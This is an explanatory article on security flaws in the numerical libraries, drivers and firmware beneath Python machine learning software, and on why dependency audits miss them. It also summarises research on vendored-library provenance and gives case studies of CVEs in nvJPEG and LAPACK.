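# Security flaws in the numerical libraries, drivers and firmware beneath machine learning software

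## The layers beneath a machine learning program, and how a dependency audit works

A machine learning program is usually a small amount of Python that depends on a large amount of other software. The Python describes a calculation. Compiled mathematics libraries carry it out, a driver in the operating system passes work to a graphics processor (GPU), and the GPU runs its own software, called firmware. Any of these layers can contain security flaws, and a flaw in a lower layer can expose data, change a result or give an attacker control of the machine.

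Organisations look for known flaws with a dependency audit, which lists a program's software components and looks each one up in databases of published flaws. The common audits for Python start from a list of Python packages. Much of the software beneath a machine learning program is either bundled inside those packages without being listed separately or installed some other way. An audit can therefore find no flaws on a machine whose driver or linear algebra library has one that its supplier announced months ago. A single matrix multiplication passes through nearly all of this software on its way from Python to the hardware.

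### From a line of Python to the GPU

If A and B are matrices, the entry in row i and column j of their product is the sum of A(i, k) × B(k, j) over every k. Computing the product of two square matrices with 4,096 rows takes about 137 billion multiplications and additions, which would take hours in an ordinary Python loop. In PyTorch, the most popular framework for neural networks, the programmer writes `torch.matmul(a, b)`, which runs native code that a compiler has already turned into machine instructions. The source is usually written in C, C++, Fortran or CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPU programs.

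The first native layer is PyTorch's own native extension, the developers' term for compiled modules that a project writes alongside its Python code. Red Hat's *PyTorch Call Stack Deep Dive* (2026) traces a different operation, `logaddexp`, through this layer, but most operations on tensors, PyTorch's multi-dimensional arrays, use the same machinery. More than 20 C++ function calls can lie between the Python line and the arithmetic. A generated function checks the types of the arguments and converts the Python objects into C++ ones. A dispatcher then picks an implementation based on the device that holds the data, the number type, the memory layout and whether training needs gradients. In the source code that Red Hat's *Understanding ATen* (2026) reproduces, each tensor has a shape, a device and strides, which are the distances in memory between neighbouring entries along each dimension.

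The PyTorch project supplies this layer as a wheel, the ready-built file format for most Python packages. Users install it with pip, Python's package installer, and update it by installing a newer release. The Linux wheels that PyTorch published for version 2.15.0 in October 2026 are roughly half a gigabyte each. The layer runs in user mode, with the rights of whoever started the Python program.

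For the multiplication itself, PyTorch generally calls a library that implements BLAS, the standard interface for basic linear algebra. (Its companion, LAPACK, covers matrix factorisation.) OpenBLAS is an open-source implementation of BLAS, oneMKL is Intel's, and cuBLAS is NVIDIA's for GPUs. According to an older answer in the PyTorch forum thread *Matrix multiplication source code*, batched multiplication on a CPU uses PyTorch's own code for very small matrices and MKL for larger floating-point ones, if the build includes MKL; on a GPU, it uses cuBLAS, or rocBLAS on AMD hardware. The file names in that answer have since changed, but the GPU source code in Supermodel's *gemm_internal Class* still selects between cuBLAS and its variant cuBLASLt.

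The library at this level depends on who built the package. According to NumPy documentation quoted by harningle (2024), NumPy, the standard Python array package, comes with OpenBLAS when installed with pip but may come with MKL when installed with conda, another installer. *This Shit is Hard*, by Chainguard, a company that rebuilds open-source packages from source, reports that the printed configuration of the official PyTorch build included oneMKL 2024.2. PyTorch's instructions for building on Linux call for `mkl-static`, a form of MKL that the build tools copy into PyTorch's binaries.

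Chainguard's engineers then encountered a crash that showed how even the people who build the software can be unaware of what it contains. Two copies of OpenBLAS were running in one process. One was in NumPy's installation directory, as expected. The other was in Chainguard's own PyTorch wheel, because the build scripts had found OpenBLAS on the build machine and included it without anyone asking for it. The official PyTorch wheel does not contain OpenBLAS. Developers can also change the underlying libraries deliberately while the user's Python code stays the same. PyTorch's *pypi torch 2.12.0* records that version 2.12 moved several GPU linear algebra operations from a library called MAGMA to NVIDIA's cuSOLVER or cuBLAS.

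NVIDIA's GPU libraries, by contrast, come in separate packages. The dependency list of PyTorch's *torch 2.15.0* (2026) pins `cuda-toolkit` at version 13.2.2, with options that bring in cuBLAS, the CUDA runtime and eight other components, and it pins several more NVIDIA libraries by exact version. The list does not include MKL or OpenBLAS. The separate packages are mostly a way to reduce the size of the PyTorch wheel. A wheel that links to cuBLAS at run time is far smaller than one that contains a copy, and PyTorch (2026) describes large binaries as a burden for users and for the maintainers of PyPI, the public index from which pip downloads packages.

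The CUDA runtime provides the functions that reserve GPU memory and start work on the device. It depends on the driver library `libcuda.so`, and both run in user mode. NVIDIA's *Why CUDA Compatibility* places the runtime in the CUDA Toolkit and `libcuda.so` in the driver package, together with the parts that run inside the operating system. A pip user gets the runtime without noticing, while a system administrator or cloud provider installs the driver package.

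The kernel driver sits below `libcuda.so` and is the privileged part of the operating system that controls the GPU. ("Kernel" here refers to the operating system's kernel, not to the functions that run on the GPU, which GPU programmers also call kernels.) According to *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the driver allocates GPU memory, submits commands, switches between programs and builds the page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations. The driver controls these tables to keep one process out of another's GPU memory. It runs in kernel mode, where the processor places almost no limit on what code may read or change.

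The last layer before the arithmetic units is a small processor on the GPU, which NVIDIA calls the GPU System Processor (GSP) and uses to start and manage the device. According to an NVIDIA note quoted in Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*, the driver is now split into two parts, one on the host's CPU and one on the GSP. NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware* explains that the firmware files come with the driver and that all GPUs from the Turing generation onwards use them by default. Updating the driver therefore updates this firmware too. Lin and colleagues class the GSP as privileged hardware, along with the GPU's memory management unit, which enforces the page tables.

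Other firmware is installed separately from the driver. The card stores some of it, and the server's management controller has its own. This controller, which GPU servers normally have, is a small separate computer on the mainboard that administrators use to restart and update the machine remotely. It can act on the whole server even when the main operating system is off. The hardware vendors supply this firmware, and someone has to install it with the vendor's tools.

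These layers can be updated separately. A newer NVIDIA driver works with an older toolkit, and within limits an older driver works with a newer toolkit. NVIDIA's *CUDA Compatibility* presents this as a convenience for data centres that update drivers less often than applications. For an audit, it means that the PyTorch version narrows down the driver version but does not determine it, so two machines with identical Python packages can have drivers released years apart.

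### Memory errors

Many of the flaws in native code are memory errors, bugs in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. Suppose a C program holds an array `a` of four numbers, eight bytes each, starting at address 1000. The compiler turns `a[i]` into "the eight bytes at address 1000 + 8i", so the valid positions, 0 to 3, occupy addresses 1000 to 1031. C does not check the index against the array's length. If a mistake sets i to 4, the program reads or writes the eight bytes at address 1032, which may hold part of a password, the length of another array, or the location of the function the program will run next. Python checks the index at every access and stops with an error if it is out of range.

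A program that reads past the end of a buffer can leak data, and one that writes past the end can overwrite other data, causing anything from a wrong number in a matrix to a crash. If the overwritten value is the address of a function, an attacker who controls what the program writes may be able to choose which code runs next.

Matrices need longer address calculations, which leave more room for error. The program finds entry (i, j) of a tensor by multiplying i by one stride and j by another and adding both to a starting address, so a wrong shape or stride can put the address outside the array. A BLAS routine receives a starting address, the dimensions and the spacing between columns, but not the length of the memory at that address, so it cannot check whether the matrix fits. Large matrices can also overflow the integer used to count their entries. A matrix with 50,000 rows and 50,000 columns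 has 2.5 billion entries, but the largest signed 32-bit integer is 2,147,483,647, so a program that computes the count in 32 bits typically gets a negative number. It may then reserve too little memory or access memory before the start of the array.

C and C++ leave bounds checks to the programmer for speed. The programmer must also release memory at the right moment, and using memory after releasing it is another common error. Fortran compilers can insert bounds checks, though production builds usually omit them. CUDA follows the rules of C++ and adds thousands of threads, each of which computes its own index. To process 1,000 entries in blocks of 256 threads, a program starts four blocks, or 1,024 threads, and the programmer must write a test that keeps the extra 24 from accessing memory.

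The GPU's hardware catches only some of these mistakes because it checks memory access by page. Lin and colleagues report that NVIDIA's driver uses 2 MB pages for ordinary CUDA allocations, so an access a few bytes past the end of an array will often land in memory that the program may legitimately use, and cause no fault. When the access does fall outside that memory, CUDA stops with an "illegal memory access" error. Routine updates sometimes include fixes for such errors. *pypi torch 2.12.1*, the notes for a PyTorch bug-fix release, lists one in a convolution routine on NVIDIA's B100 and B200 GPUs, fixed by moving to a newer version of Triton, the GPU compiler that PyTorch depends on. The notes list the bug as a regression and don't indicate that an attacker could have used it. Many memory errors only cause crashes. But a dependency audit doesn't check release notes, so it will miss a bug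 fixed this way unless somebody also publishes a security notice.

### Privilege and shared machines

The damage from a memory error depends on the layer in which it occurs. An attacker who exploits one in cuBLAS or OpenBLAS gains at most the access the Python process already had, which may well include training data, model weights and passwords for other services. A memory error in the kernel driver can give the attacker control of the entire operating system.

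It also depends on who else uses the machine. Cloud providers and universities commonly divide one server among several tenants, the customers or users who share a machine or a GPU. They can separate tenants with containers or virtual machines. A container is a group of processes that has its own view of files and network but runs on the host's kernel. A virtual machine has a complete operating system, including its own kernel, and behaves like a separate computer. The hypervisor is the software that divides a physical server into virtual machines.

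Containers on one GPU server share the host's kernel driver, so a flaw in that driver affects every tenant, however carefully each has chosen its Python packages. A virtual machine with its own GPU usually runs its own copy of the driver, and an attacker who compromises that copy must still get past the hypervisor. Tenants can also share a GPU. Lin and colleagues describe processes taking turns on a single GPU, and an NVIDIA service that runs work from different users on it at the same time in container deployments. In both cases, the separation between tenants depends on the page tables that the driver builds.

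### Running an audit

A typical tool is `pip-audit`, from the Python Packaging Authority, which maintains Python's main packaging tools. Astral, the company behind the Python package manager uv, has a faster alternative, `uv audit`, in preview.

First, pip-audit identifies the packages to check. It can read the metadata of the packages installed in a Python environment, or a manifest, a file in which the developer lists what the program requires. If the manifest names only the direct requirements, pip-audit works out the rest as pip would, by finding what each package requires in turn.

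pip-audit takes each package's name and version from the list (for example, `flask` and `0.5`) and sends each pair to a database of advisories, which are published notices that certain versions of a component contain a flaw. By default it uses the Python Packaging Advisory Database, which draws much of its content from the United States' National Vulnerability Database, according to PortSwigger's *Pip-audit*. The user can choose the Open Source Vulnerabilities database (OSV) instead.

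Finally, the tool prints the matches. In PyPA's sample run, Flask 0.5, an old release of a web framework, produces two matches, one for a flaw fixed in version 1.0 and one for a flaw fixed in 0.12.3. If the tool finds no matches, it prints "No known vulnerabilities found". It compares package names and version numbers and doesn't examine the packages' code for flaws. It also doesn't check reachability, which is whether the application's own code can cause the flawed function to run, so some matches will not matter to a given user.

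The lookup uses two kinds of identifier, one for flaws and one for components. A CVE number, such as CVE-2019-1010083 for one of the Flask flaws, publicly identifies a single flaw and often comes with a CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10. Other databases may give the same flaw additional labels. In the sample run, the Flask flaw is also PYSEC-2019-179 in the Python database and has a third number from GitHub, and pip-audit treats these as aliases.

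The newer scheme for identifying components is the package URL, which combines a packaging system with a name and usually a version. *PEP 770* (Larson, 2025), a standard for recording the contents of Python packages, gives `pkg:pypi/pillow` for the imaging package Pillow on PyPI and `pkg:rpm/almalinux/libssl3@3.2.0` for a library from the AlmaLinux distribution. The older scheme, Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), is used by the National Vulnerability Database and identifies a product by vendor, product name and version. Names may not translate neatly between the two schemes, because a package URL identifies one distributor's package, while a CPE name covers the product regardless of who distributes it.

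### The three conditions for a match

An audit reports a flaw in a component only if the component is on its dependency list, the list identifies the component correctly, and the vulnerability database has an advisory under that identity that covers the version in use.

A dependency audit of Pillow fails at the first step. Pillow's wheel contains 16 compiled libraries from other projects, and Larson reports that two common scanners, Syft and Grype, detect none of them. Libraries copied into a package this way are called vendored libraries. Build tools include them so that the package works on many versions of Linux, but Python's package metadata has no field for describing them. PyPA tells users not to expect pip-audit to flag a vulnerable shared library that a popular package uses, because the library's version number has little to do with the package's.

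Drivers and firmware are missing from the list because pip did not install them. According to the community guide pypackaging-native, pip does not even take into account whether the machine has a GPU.

An accurate version number can still mislead an audit, because Linux distributions regularly repair an old release without changing its original version number, a practice called backporting. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Debian 9, whose package of the encryption library OpenSSL stayed at upstream version 1.1.0l through eleven Debian revisions that fixed 25 CVEs. An audit that checks only for "1.1.0l" cannot distinguish a patched copy from an unpatched one. It also needs the binary's provenance, which consists of its source, its build and the exact package revision it came from. Audits can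 also raise false alarms. *Adding auditing to pip*, from PyCoder's Weekly, describes running pip-audit on an Ubuntu system and getting a warning about Babel, a translation package, for a flaw that Ubuntu had already patched.

Different PyTorch releases can obtain the same NVIDIA library through differently named packages. An older PyTorch wheel required `nvidia-cublas-cu12`, whose name includes the CUDA generation, while torch 2.15.0 obtains cuBLAS through `cuda-toolkit`. An advisory that names one package will not match another, even where the flawed code is the same.

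The third condition can fail even when the flaw is publicly known. Alexopoulos and colleagues give the example of igraph, a Python package for network analysis whose wheel contains a vulnerable copy of the XML library libxml2. The flaw, CVE-2025-6021, is in libxml2, so a lookup for `igraph` finds it only if somebody has issued a second advisory for igraph. If developers repair a memory error as an ordinary bug, there may be no advisory at all.

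The table applies the conditions to each layer, for an audit that starts from a list of Python packages. The entries are predictions based on how each layer gets onto the machine, and some are more certain than others. For example, pip does not list kernel drivers, but finding out how often cuBLAS advisories name the wheel would require checking the advisory records.

| Layer | Usual route onto the machine | Condition it tends to fail |
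|---|---|---|
| Python code of a package | pip | None |
| The package's native extension | pip, in the same wheel | Advisory exists, if developers fix memory errors as ordinary bugs |
| OpenBLAS or oneMKL inside a wheel | pip, without an entry of its own | Listed; then identified, if the exact build is unknown |
| cuBLAS and the CUDA runtime | pip, as separate packages | Advisory exists, if the notice names the CUDA Toolkit and not the wheel |
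| `libcuda.so` and the kernel driver | Driver package | Listed |
| GSP firmware | Driver package | Listed |
| Firmware on the card or the management controller | Hardware vendor's update tools | Listed; then identified, if vendors rename shared code |

Some of these rows change if the audit starts from a different list. Debian distributes the GSP firmware as an operating-system package, so a scanner that reads Debian's package list can find it. NVIDIA's `nvidia-smi` command also prints the firmware version on a running machine. The scan has to run on the host, but many teams scan the container image (the bundle of files a container starts from), which does not include the kernel driver.

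## Surveys of the native code inside Python packages

Many of the compiled libraries that a dependency audit misses come inside ordinary Python wheels. According to Alexopoulos and colleagues, about 2% of the 100,000 most popular PyPI packages contain a copy of somebody else's library, and those packages affect 28% of PyPI through chains of dependencies. A tool called auditwheel makes many of these copies so that one wheel can run on many versions of Linux.

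### How auditwheel builds a portable wheel

A compiled Python extension on Linux usually relies on shared libraries, which are separate files of native code (with `.so` in their names) that several programs can use. The extension file lists the libraries it needs, and the operating system loads them when Python imports the package. If one is missing from the user's machine, the import fails. A newly compiled NumPy needs a BLAS and LAPACK library and a Fortran runtime from outside the wheel, so according to NumPy's *Building redistributable binaries*, it will run only on the system that built it.

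The manylinux standards limit which system libraries a portable wheel may rely on. *PEP 600*, the standard behind today's manylinux wheels, explains that developers have to bundle any others into the wheel.

auditwheel starts by reading each extension's list of required libraries and setting aside the ones that the standard allows. In a sample run in PyPI's *auditwheel*, the package cffi needs three libraries. Two are standard parts of Linux, which leaves libffi. The `auditwheel repair` command copies libffi from the build machine's system directory into a folder in the wheel, then edits the extension's search path so that it finds the copy there. auditwheel also renames the copies it makes, adding eight characters from a hash, which is a fingerprint computed from the file's contents, and changes the extension's list to match. The copy of libxml2 in igraph, for example, becomes `libxml2-3998bec4.so.2.9.1`.

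The new name prevents clashes between unrelated packages that need different versions of the same library. If the file names were identical, one package could load the other's copy. A contributor to *auditwheel repair*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, expects that this would cause a crash.

After installation, neither pip nor Debian's package manager identifies igraph's copy of libxml2 as libxml2. pip records igraph's name, version and files, so it lists the library only as one of igraph's files. Debian's package manager doesn't track the copy because it tracks only files it installed itself. When Debian fixes a flaw in libxml2, the update replaces the system's copy but not igraph's. Users of igraph get the fix only after its developers build a new wheel and the users install it.

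Python's developers argued about this drawback of bundling from the start. Alexopoulos and colleagues quote PEP 513, the first manylinux standard, which makes projects that bundle a library such as OpenSSL responsible for updating it promptly. In a draft PEP, Stufft (2016) quotes an objection from M.-A. Lemburg, who thought wheels would silently override the libraries that Linux users expect their distribution to keep secure.

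auditwheel does not catch everything. Some programs load libraries by name while they are running, and those names do not appear in the extension's list, so auditwheel misses them. Developers then have to copy the library some other way. Many use their own build scripts in any case: of the 1,878 packages in which Alexopoulos and colleagues found vendored libraries, 881 used auditwheel.

### Static linking and copied source code

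A vendored library is a separate file whose name a scanner can read. With static linking, the build tools instead copy the library's compiled functions into the extension's own file, where the library's name and version may not appear. PyTorch's build instructions for Linux link oneMKL statically. The printed build configuration gives the oneMKL version, but an audit of package names would miss it.

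PyTorch also compiles other projects from source and builds much of their code into its own libraries. The `third_party` folder in its repository points to fixed revisions of outside projects, including Intel's oneDNN, which speeds up neural network operations on CPUs, and Google's XNNPACK, which does similar work, mainly for phones and browsers. A revision can fall between two releases, so the code has no exact version number to compare with an advisory. The build tools may also drop functions that PyTorch never calls, or merge small functions into larger ones, so someone who examines the finished file may recognise only part of the original library.

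The existing surveys count only separate library files, so they leave out statically linked code, which is common in the large machine learning frameworks.

### Counting phantom dependencies

Endor Labs, a software security company, introduced the term "phantom dependency" in 2023 for a component that a program contains but that no packaging metadata mentions. Larson's *Unmasking Phantom Dependencies with Software Bill-of-Materials as Ecosystem-Neutral Metadata* gives the example of Pillow, which bundles libwebp, a library that decodes WebP images. Attackers were already exploiting CVE-2023-4863, a flaw in libwebp that was also exploitable through Pillow's functions. Users who did not know that Pillow contained libwebp might not have known they needed to update Pillow.

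Larson searched the 5,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI for the folder that auditwheel creates and found it in 212 of them, or about 4%. The most common library was libgcc_s, a support library for programs built with the GCC compiler, which appeared in 112 packages. OpenBLAS appeared in only six, but together those six had about 600 million downloads a month, slightly more than the 35 packages that contained the encryption library libssl. Package counts therefore greatly understate how many machines have a copy of a numerical library.

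Larson calls the figure of 212 a lower bound, and the later survey by Alexopoulos and colleagues supports this. Fewer than half of the 1,878 packages they identified used auditwheel, so a search for its folder would miss most of them. Their survey is also limited, because it counts a file as a vendored library only if a Linux distribution also offers that library.

### Tracing a copy back to its source

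Finding a vendored library is easier than deciding whether it is vulnerable, because Linux distributions backport fixes to older versions. The file name of igraph's copy of libxml2 gives the upstream version as 2.9.1. The libxml2 project fixed CVE-2025-6021 in version 2.14.4, but igraph's copy may already contain a backported fix. Alexopoulos and colleagues wrote the tool PyXSieve to find out exactly where each copy came from.

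PyXSieve first removes the additions from the file name, which leaves `libxml2.so`. It then hashes only the machine code and the constants stored with it, which are the same as in the original. A hash of the whole file would not match, because auditwheel has edited the search path and the list of required libraries. PyXSieve looks up its hash in a database of about 326,000 package versions from Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora, CentOS and related collections, some dating from 1996. igraph's copy matches Red Hat's package `libxml2 2.9.1-6.el7_9.6`, which is vulnerable.

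If nothing matches, PyXSieve assumes that the developers compiled the library from the original project's unmodified source code, and then has to work out which version they used. Searching the file for text that looks like a version number is reliable for only 12 of the 50 most frequently vendored libraries. Another 33 store the version in some other form, and five do not store it at all. FreeType, a library for drawing fonts, for example, has a function that returns the version as three separate integers. The team therefore wrote a short program for each library that obtains the version in whatever way that library allows. They also had a language model write these programs for the next 50 libraries, and it succeeded for 38 of the 39 that contain version information.

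The assumption that the source was unmodified could easily have been wrong, since makers of Android devices, for example, routinely patch the libraries they include. The team checked it by reading the build scripts for 94 copies that had no match in the database. For 91 of them, the developers had compiled the upstream source at the version PyXSieve inferred. The other three came through Conan and Conda, two other packaging systems, which had also compiled them from source.

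PyXSieve identified the exact origin of 73.4% of the vendored copies, and of 94.9% of the copies of libraries with at least one CVE. The second figure matters more for an audit, because a library without CVEs could not produce a CVE match.

### Backported fixes and false alarms

Alexopoulos and colleagues compared their own tool, PyXSieve, with four earlier ones on 217 binaries. They measured precision, the share of reported flaws that the binary really has. None of the earlier tools scored above 32.9%, so more than two-thirds of their warnings were false. PyXSieve scored 100% and found 99.5% of the real flaws. Perfect precision in a test by a tool's own developers calls for some caution, but the reasons for the other tools' errors are fairly clear.

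Some of the errors come from misidentified versions. Insight, BinaryAI and LibvDiff compare a binary with known versions and choose the most similar, which works badly when two versions differ only by a bug fix. Insight identified the correct version for 68 of the 217 binaries. cve-bin-tool, which searches for version text, was right in 86 of the 92 cases where it gave an answer, but its precision was still no higher than 32.9%. Even a correct version number is a poor guide if the distribution has fixed the flaw without changing the number.

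Insight correctly identified the OpenSSL library in pygit2, a package for working with Git repositories, as version 1.0.2k. CVE-2021-23841 affects versions before 1.0.2y, but this copy came from a Red Hat package, `1.0.2k-24.el7_9`, that already contained the fix. PyCoder's Weekly describes the same version number in aerospike, whose wheel takes OpenSSL from CentOS 7.

Insight's developers had warned the maintainers of five popular packages, including the GPU compiler Triton, that the packages contained 13 vulnerable libraries. Alexopoulos and colleagues rechecked the 13 warnings and found that 12 were false when sent. One report to psycopg, which connects Python to PostgreSQL databases, covered eight libraries, none of which had the reported flaws. The only correct warning concerned the copy of OpenSSL in OpenCV's Python package. OpenCV's developers had compiled it from source, so it lacked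 any distribution's patches.

An earlier version of the paper shows how much provenance matters for ten common libraries. The team chose one CVE for each library and counted the packages whose latest wheels contained a vulnerable copy.

| Library | Packages containing it | Vulnerable, judging by version number | Vulnerable, judging by provenance | Package's Python code can reach the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
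| OpenSSL | 241 | 179 | 102 | 6 |
| PCRE2 | 70 | 61 | 2 | 1 |
| curl | 67 | 37 | 8 | 0 |
| FreeType | 64 | 54 | 34 | 3 |
| LZ4 | 62 | 50 | 18 | 1 |
| HDF5 | 61 | 47 | 47 | 15 |
| ICU | 57 | 34 | 10 | 2 |
| FFmpeg | 53 | 18 | 17 | 3 |
| libxml2 | 50 | 45 | 28 | 6 |
| SQLite | 31 | 13 | 7 | 2 |

Checking version numbers alone produces 538 warnings across the ten libraries, and accounting for where each copy came from reduces that to 273. This removes nearly all the warnings about PCRE2, which searches text for patterns, because most copies come from Linux distributions. It removes none of the warnings about HDF5, which stores large numerical datasets. Debian and Red Hat no longer officially support HDF5, so the vulnerable copies typically come straight from upstream source and contain no backported fixes.

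### Which packages can run the flawed code

A vulnerable copy is harmless to an application that never runs the flawed function. To check whether an application can reach that function, Alexopoulos and colleagues build a call graph, a map of which functions can call which others. They use one program to map the Python code and another, Ghidra, to map the compiled code, then join the two maps wherever a Python function has a native implementation.

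The package scppin shows why an audit needs both reachability and provenance. Suppose a user installs it with pip on a Debian 13 machine. scppin depends on igraph, whose native extension calls libxml2, and the call graph contains a complete path from scppin to the flawed function, `xmlBuildQName`. The same path would exist if igraph's copy of libxml2 had the fix, because the patched function has the same name. Only the copy's provenance shows that scppin is affected. The Debian package list would not help, because any libxml2 on it is Debian's own, while igraph loads a copy from Red Hat.

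For the ten CVEs in the table, the team found 39 packages that contained a vulnerable copy and could reach the flaw from their own Python code. Together these packages have more than 47 million downloads a month, but over 35 million of those are for pymssql, which connects Python to Microsoft's SQL Server.

The team then looked for packages that inherit a flaw from a dependency. For each CVE, they took a popular package containing the vulnerable library and searched for other packages that pin an affected release of that package, meaning that they require that exact version. They found 3,831, of which 312 could reach the flaw, so checking reachability cut the number of warnings by 92%. But 3,424 of the packages pin Pillow, and only 104 of those could reach its flaw, which is in FreeType. Of the other 407, 208 could reach the flaw in their dependency. Reachability analysis therefore removes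 nearly all the warnings about Pillow, which people use in many different ways, but only about half of those about the other packages in the sample.

These counts have errors in both directions. A call graph can include paths that the program would never follow, and it can miss calls that Python code chooses while running. Even if a vulnerable function is reachable, an attacker may need to control its input to exploit the flaw. But the team tested only one CVE for each of ten libraries, and OpenSSL alone has had many more. The totals of 39 and 312 cover only those ten flaws and are not an estimate for PyPI as a whole.

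The team reported its findings to the packages' maintainers, who had fixed 54 of the problems by the time of the paper's latest version.

### Why old copies stay in new wheels

A newly built wheel can contain a library with a flaw that its distribution fixed long ago. Developers usually build manylinux wheels in a container image of an old Linux system, because programs compiled on an old system also tend to run on newer ones. The image for the manylinux2014 standard uses CentOS 7, which stopped receiving security updates in June 2024. Any library that auditwheel copies from it lacks fixes for flaws discovered since then, unless the developer adds them by hand.

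A supported image can be out of date too. Many projects build their wheels with cibuildwheel, a tool that selects a particular container image for each of its releases. Alexopoulos and colleagues examined the source repositories of 1,380 packages with vendored libraries and found that 872 used cibuildwheel. Three quarters of those pinned it to a specific version, and the typical one of these was 286 days behind the latest release. Pinning makes builds repeatable and protects against a malicious update, but it can leave outdated packages in the image unless the build script updates them. The developers of skia-python, a graphics package, published a wheel with a vulnerable FreeType for this reason. The image already contained revision 9 of the FreeType package, which satisfied the build's requirements, so the build didn't install revision 10, which had the fix.

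Libraries compiled from source receive no automatic updates. Somebody has to notice the advisory, change the version in the build script and publish a new wheel, even if the package's own code hasn't changed. One maintainer called the team's report "a good wake-up call that wheels need to be recreated more regularly".

Since September 2025, auditwheel has been able to add an SBOM to the wheels it repairs, using the format Larson designed in PEP 770. This SBOM lists only the libraries that auditwheel copied from distribution packages, so a wheel may look fully documented even if it also contains libraries its developers compiled from source. Wheels published before the change still have no such list.

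### NVIDIA's packages on PyPI

PyXSieve covers only part of the software beneath a machine learning program. It handles Linux libraries for 64-bit Intel and AMD processors, and only those for which it can find a distribution package. That excludes most libraries specific to a single machine learning framework. It also misses most CUDA libraries, because Debian offers NVIDIA's toolkit only in its separate "non-free" section and the team's database concentrates on the main repositories. PyXSieve also relies on recognisable library names and code, so someone could hide a library from it by renaming or altering the file.

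Unlike vendored libraries, NVIDIA's appear in pip under their own names, so a dependency audit can look them up, but the packages contain little that an outsider could inspect. On PyPI, one release of *nvidia-cublas-cu12*, the package for cuBLAS, has wheels of 553 to 581 MB and no source code. An auditor has to rely on NVIDIA to announce flaws and on vulnerability databases to link each announcement to the right package.

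The official record of a flaw may not name the Python package that contains the affected library. In September 2025 NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2025-23275, a memory error in nvJPEG, its library for decoding JPEG images on a GPU. Certain image dimensions cause a write outside the intended GPU memory. The attacker needs an account on the machine, and a successful attack can crash the program or expose information. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23275*, the official record, lists the affected products as "NVIDIA CUDA Toolkit" before version 13.0 and "nvJPEG" before 13.0.0. Neither is the name of a package on PyPI, where the library for CUDA 12 is `nvidia-nvjpeg-cu12`.

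The databases used for Python audits do not link the flaw to a Python package. OSV's *CVE-2025-23275* (2025) gives the version range, ending at 13.0.0, but does not name the package it applies to. GitHub's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-RRW2-MP24-C2PG* (2025), lists no affected packages and is marked as not reviewed by GitHub. An audit tool that looks up `nvidia-nvjpeg-cu12` therefore finds no match in either record, even though the audit lists the package with the correct version number.

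CERN's *NVJPEG native runtime libraries*, a copy of PyPI's release list, shows 12.4.0.76, from June 2025, as the newest release of that package. This is below 13.0.0, so the official record covers it. DepScope's *nvidia-nvjpeg-cu12* reports no known vulnerabilities in the release and labels it "safe to use". The DepScope page has the same date as the release, three months before the disclosure, so its result may simply be out of date. The gap in the OSV and GitHub records does not depend on DepScope. Users apparently cannot fix the problem by updating `nvidia-nvjpeg-cu12` and would have to move to the CUDA 13 version of the library, for which NVIDIA has been using package names without the `-cu12` ending.

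cuBLAS is harder to judge. Snyk's *nvidia-cublas-cu12* lists no direct vulnerabilities for the CUDA 12 package, and DepScope's *nvidia-cublas* lists none for its CUDA 13 successor. Both may be right. But the same result would appear if NVIDIA had announced a flaw under the name "CUDA Toolkit" and nobody had linked it to the package.

Audits that start from other lists are better at detecting the nvJPEG flaw. Debian's *CVE-2025-23275* marks the `nvidia-cuda-toolkit` package as vulnerable in three Debian releases, so a scanner that uses Debian's data can warn about it. Tenable's *NVIDIA CUDA Toolkit < 13.0 Multiple Vulnerabilities* describes a Windows check that reads the version number an installed toolkit reports. Both methods find toolkits installed in the usual way for the system, but neither is designed to find a copy of nvJPEG that pip has placed among a project's Python packages.

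NVIDIA has said that from 1 October 2026 it will publish its security bulletins on GitHub in several formats, including CSAF, a standard format for machine-readable advisories, and will extend this across its product lines over time. This should make the bulletins easier for software to read, but pip-audit will benefit only if the bulletins include PyPI package names or a database such as OSV adds them.

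## Advisory records for numerical libraries

Few published security flaws concern the mathematics inside a numerical library. One is CVE-2021-4048, a memory error in LAPACK that OpenBLAS inherited. It became known through a Julia bug report in 2021, and Linux distributions patched it at very different speeds. Julia published its own advisory in 2025, but there was never one for Python's packages.

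### An out-of-bounds read in LAPACK

The flaw is in four functions that compute eigenvectors, SLARRV, DLARRV, CLARRV and ZLARRV. Each does this for a different type of number (real or complex, in single or double precision). An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix stretches or shrinks but leaves on the same line, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix scales it. Data scientists, for example, use the eigenvectors of symmetric matrices to find the directions in which a dataset varies most.

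LAPACK usually begins by reducing a symmetric matrix to a tridiagonal one, which has non-zero entries only on the main diagonal and the diagonals on either side of it. The *stemr* routines, documented on ManKier, then find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors using "relatively robust representations". One internal function finds the eigenvalues, and xLARRV (where x is S, D, C or Z) computes the matching eigenvectors. Netlib, LAPACK's home site, documents separate error codes for the two functions.

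xLARRV receives the size of the matrix, N, and the number of eigenvalues, M. A program can ask for only the eigenvalues between two limits, so M may be smaller than N, and it is 0 if there are none in that range. The function reads entry M of an array to find out how many blocks of the matrix it has to process. Fortran arrays normally start at entry 1, so if M is 0, the function reads the memory just before the array and treats whatever is there as the number of blocks. It may then keep looping past the end of the real data until the program crashes.

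Fischer (2021), in *Fix out of bounds read in slarrv*, traced this error from a bug report about Julia, a programming language for scientific computing. M was 0 in the example that crashed, which LAPACK's documentation allows, so the calling code was not at fault. The function already returned immediately if N was zero or less. Fischer's patch of 30 September 2021 adds the same test for M by changing one line in each of the four files. Fischer was not sure that this was enough, and asked LAPACK's developers for "a sanity check".

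### How the fix spread

OpenBLAS contains a copy of LAPACK's source code, so its developers had to port the patch. They split it into four changes and released them in version 0.3.18. Fischer's explanation of the patch does not mention security, and a dependency audit at that point would have found no advisory.

On 17 November, McTaggart (2021) opened Red Hat's report on the bug, *CVE-2021-4048 lapack*, with a two-sentence description and a link to VulnDB, a commercial database whose entry only customers could read. Working from little more than a file name and the number of the fixed release, Tomas Hoger of Red Hat found the change in OpenBLAS, then the LAPACK patch, and finally the Julia bug report. The CVE appeared on 8 December, ten weeks after Fischer's patch. A week earlier, LAPACK's developers had still not published a release containing the fix.

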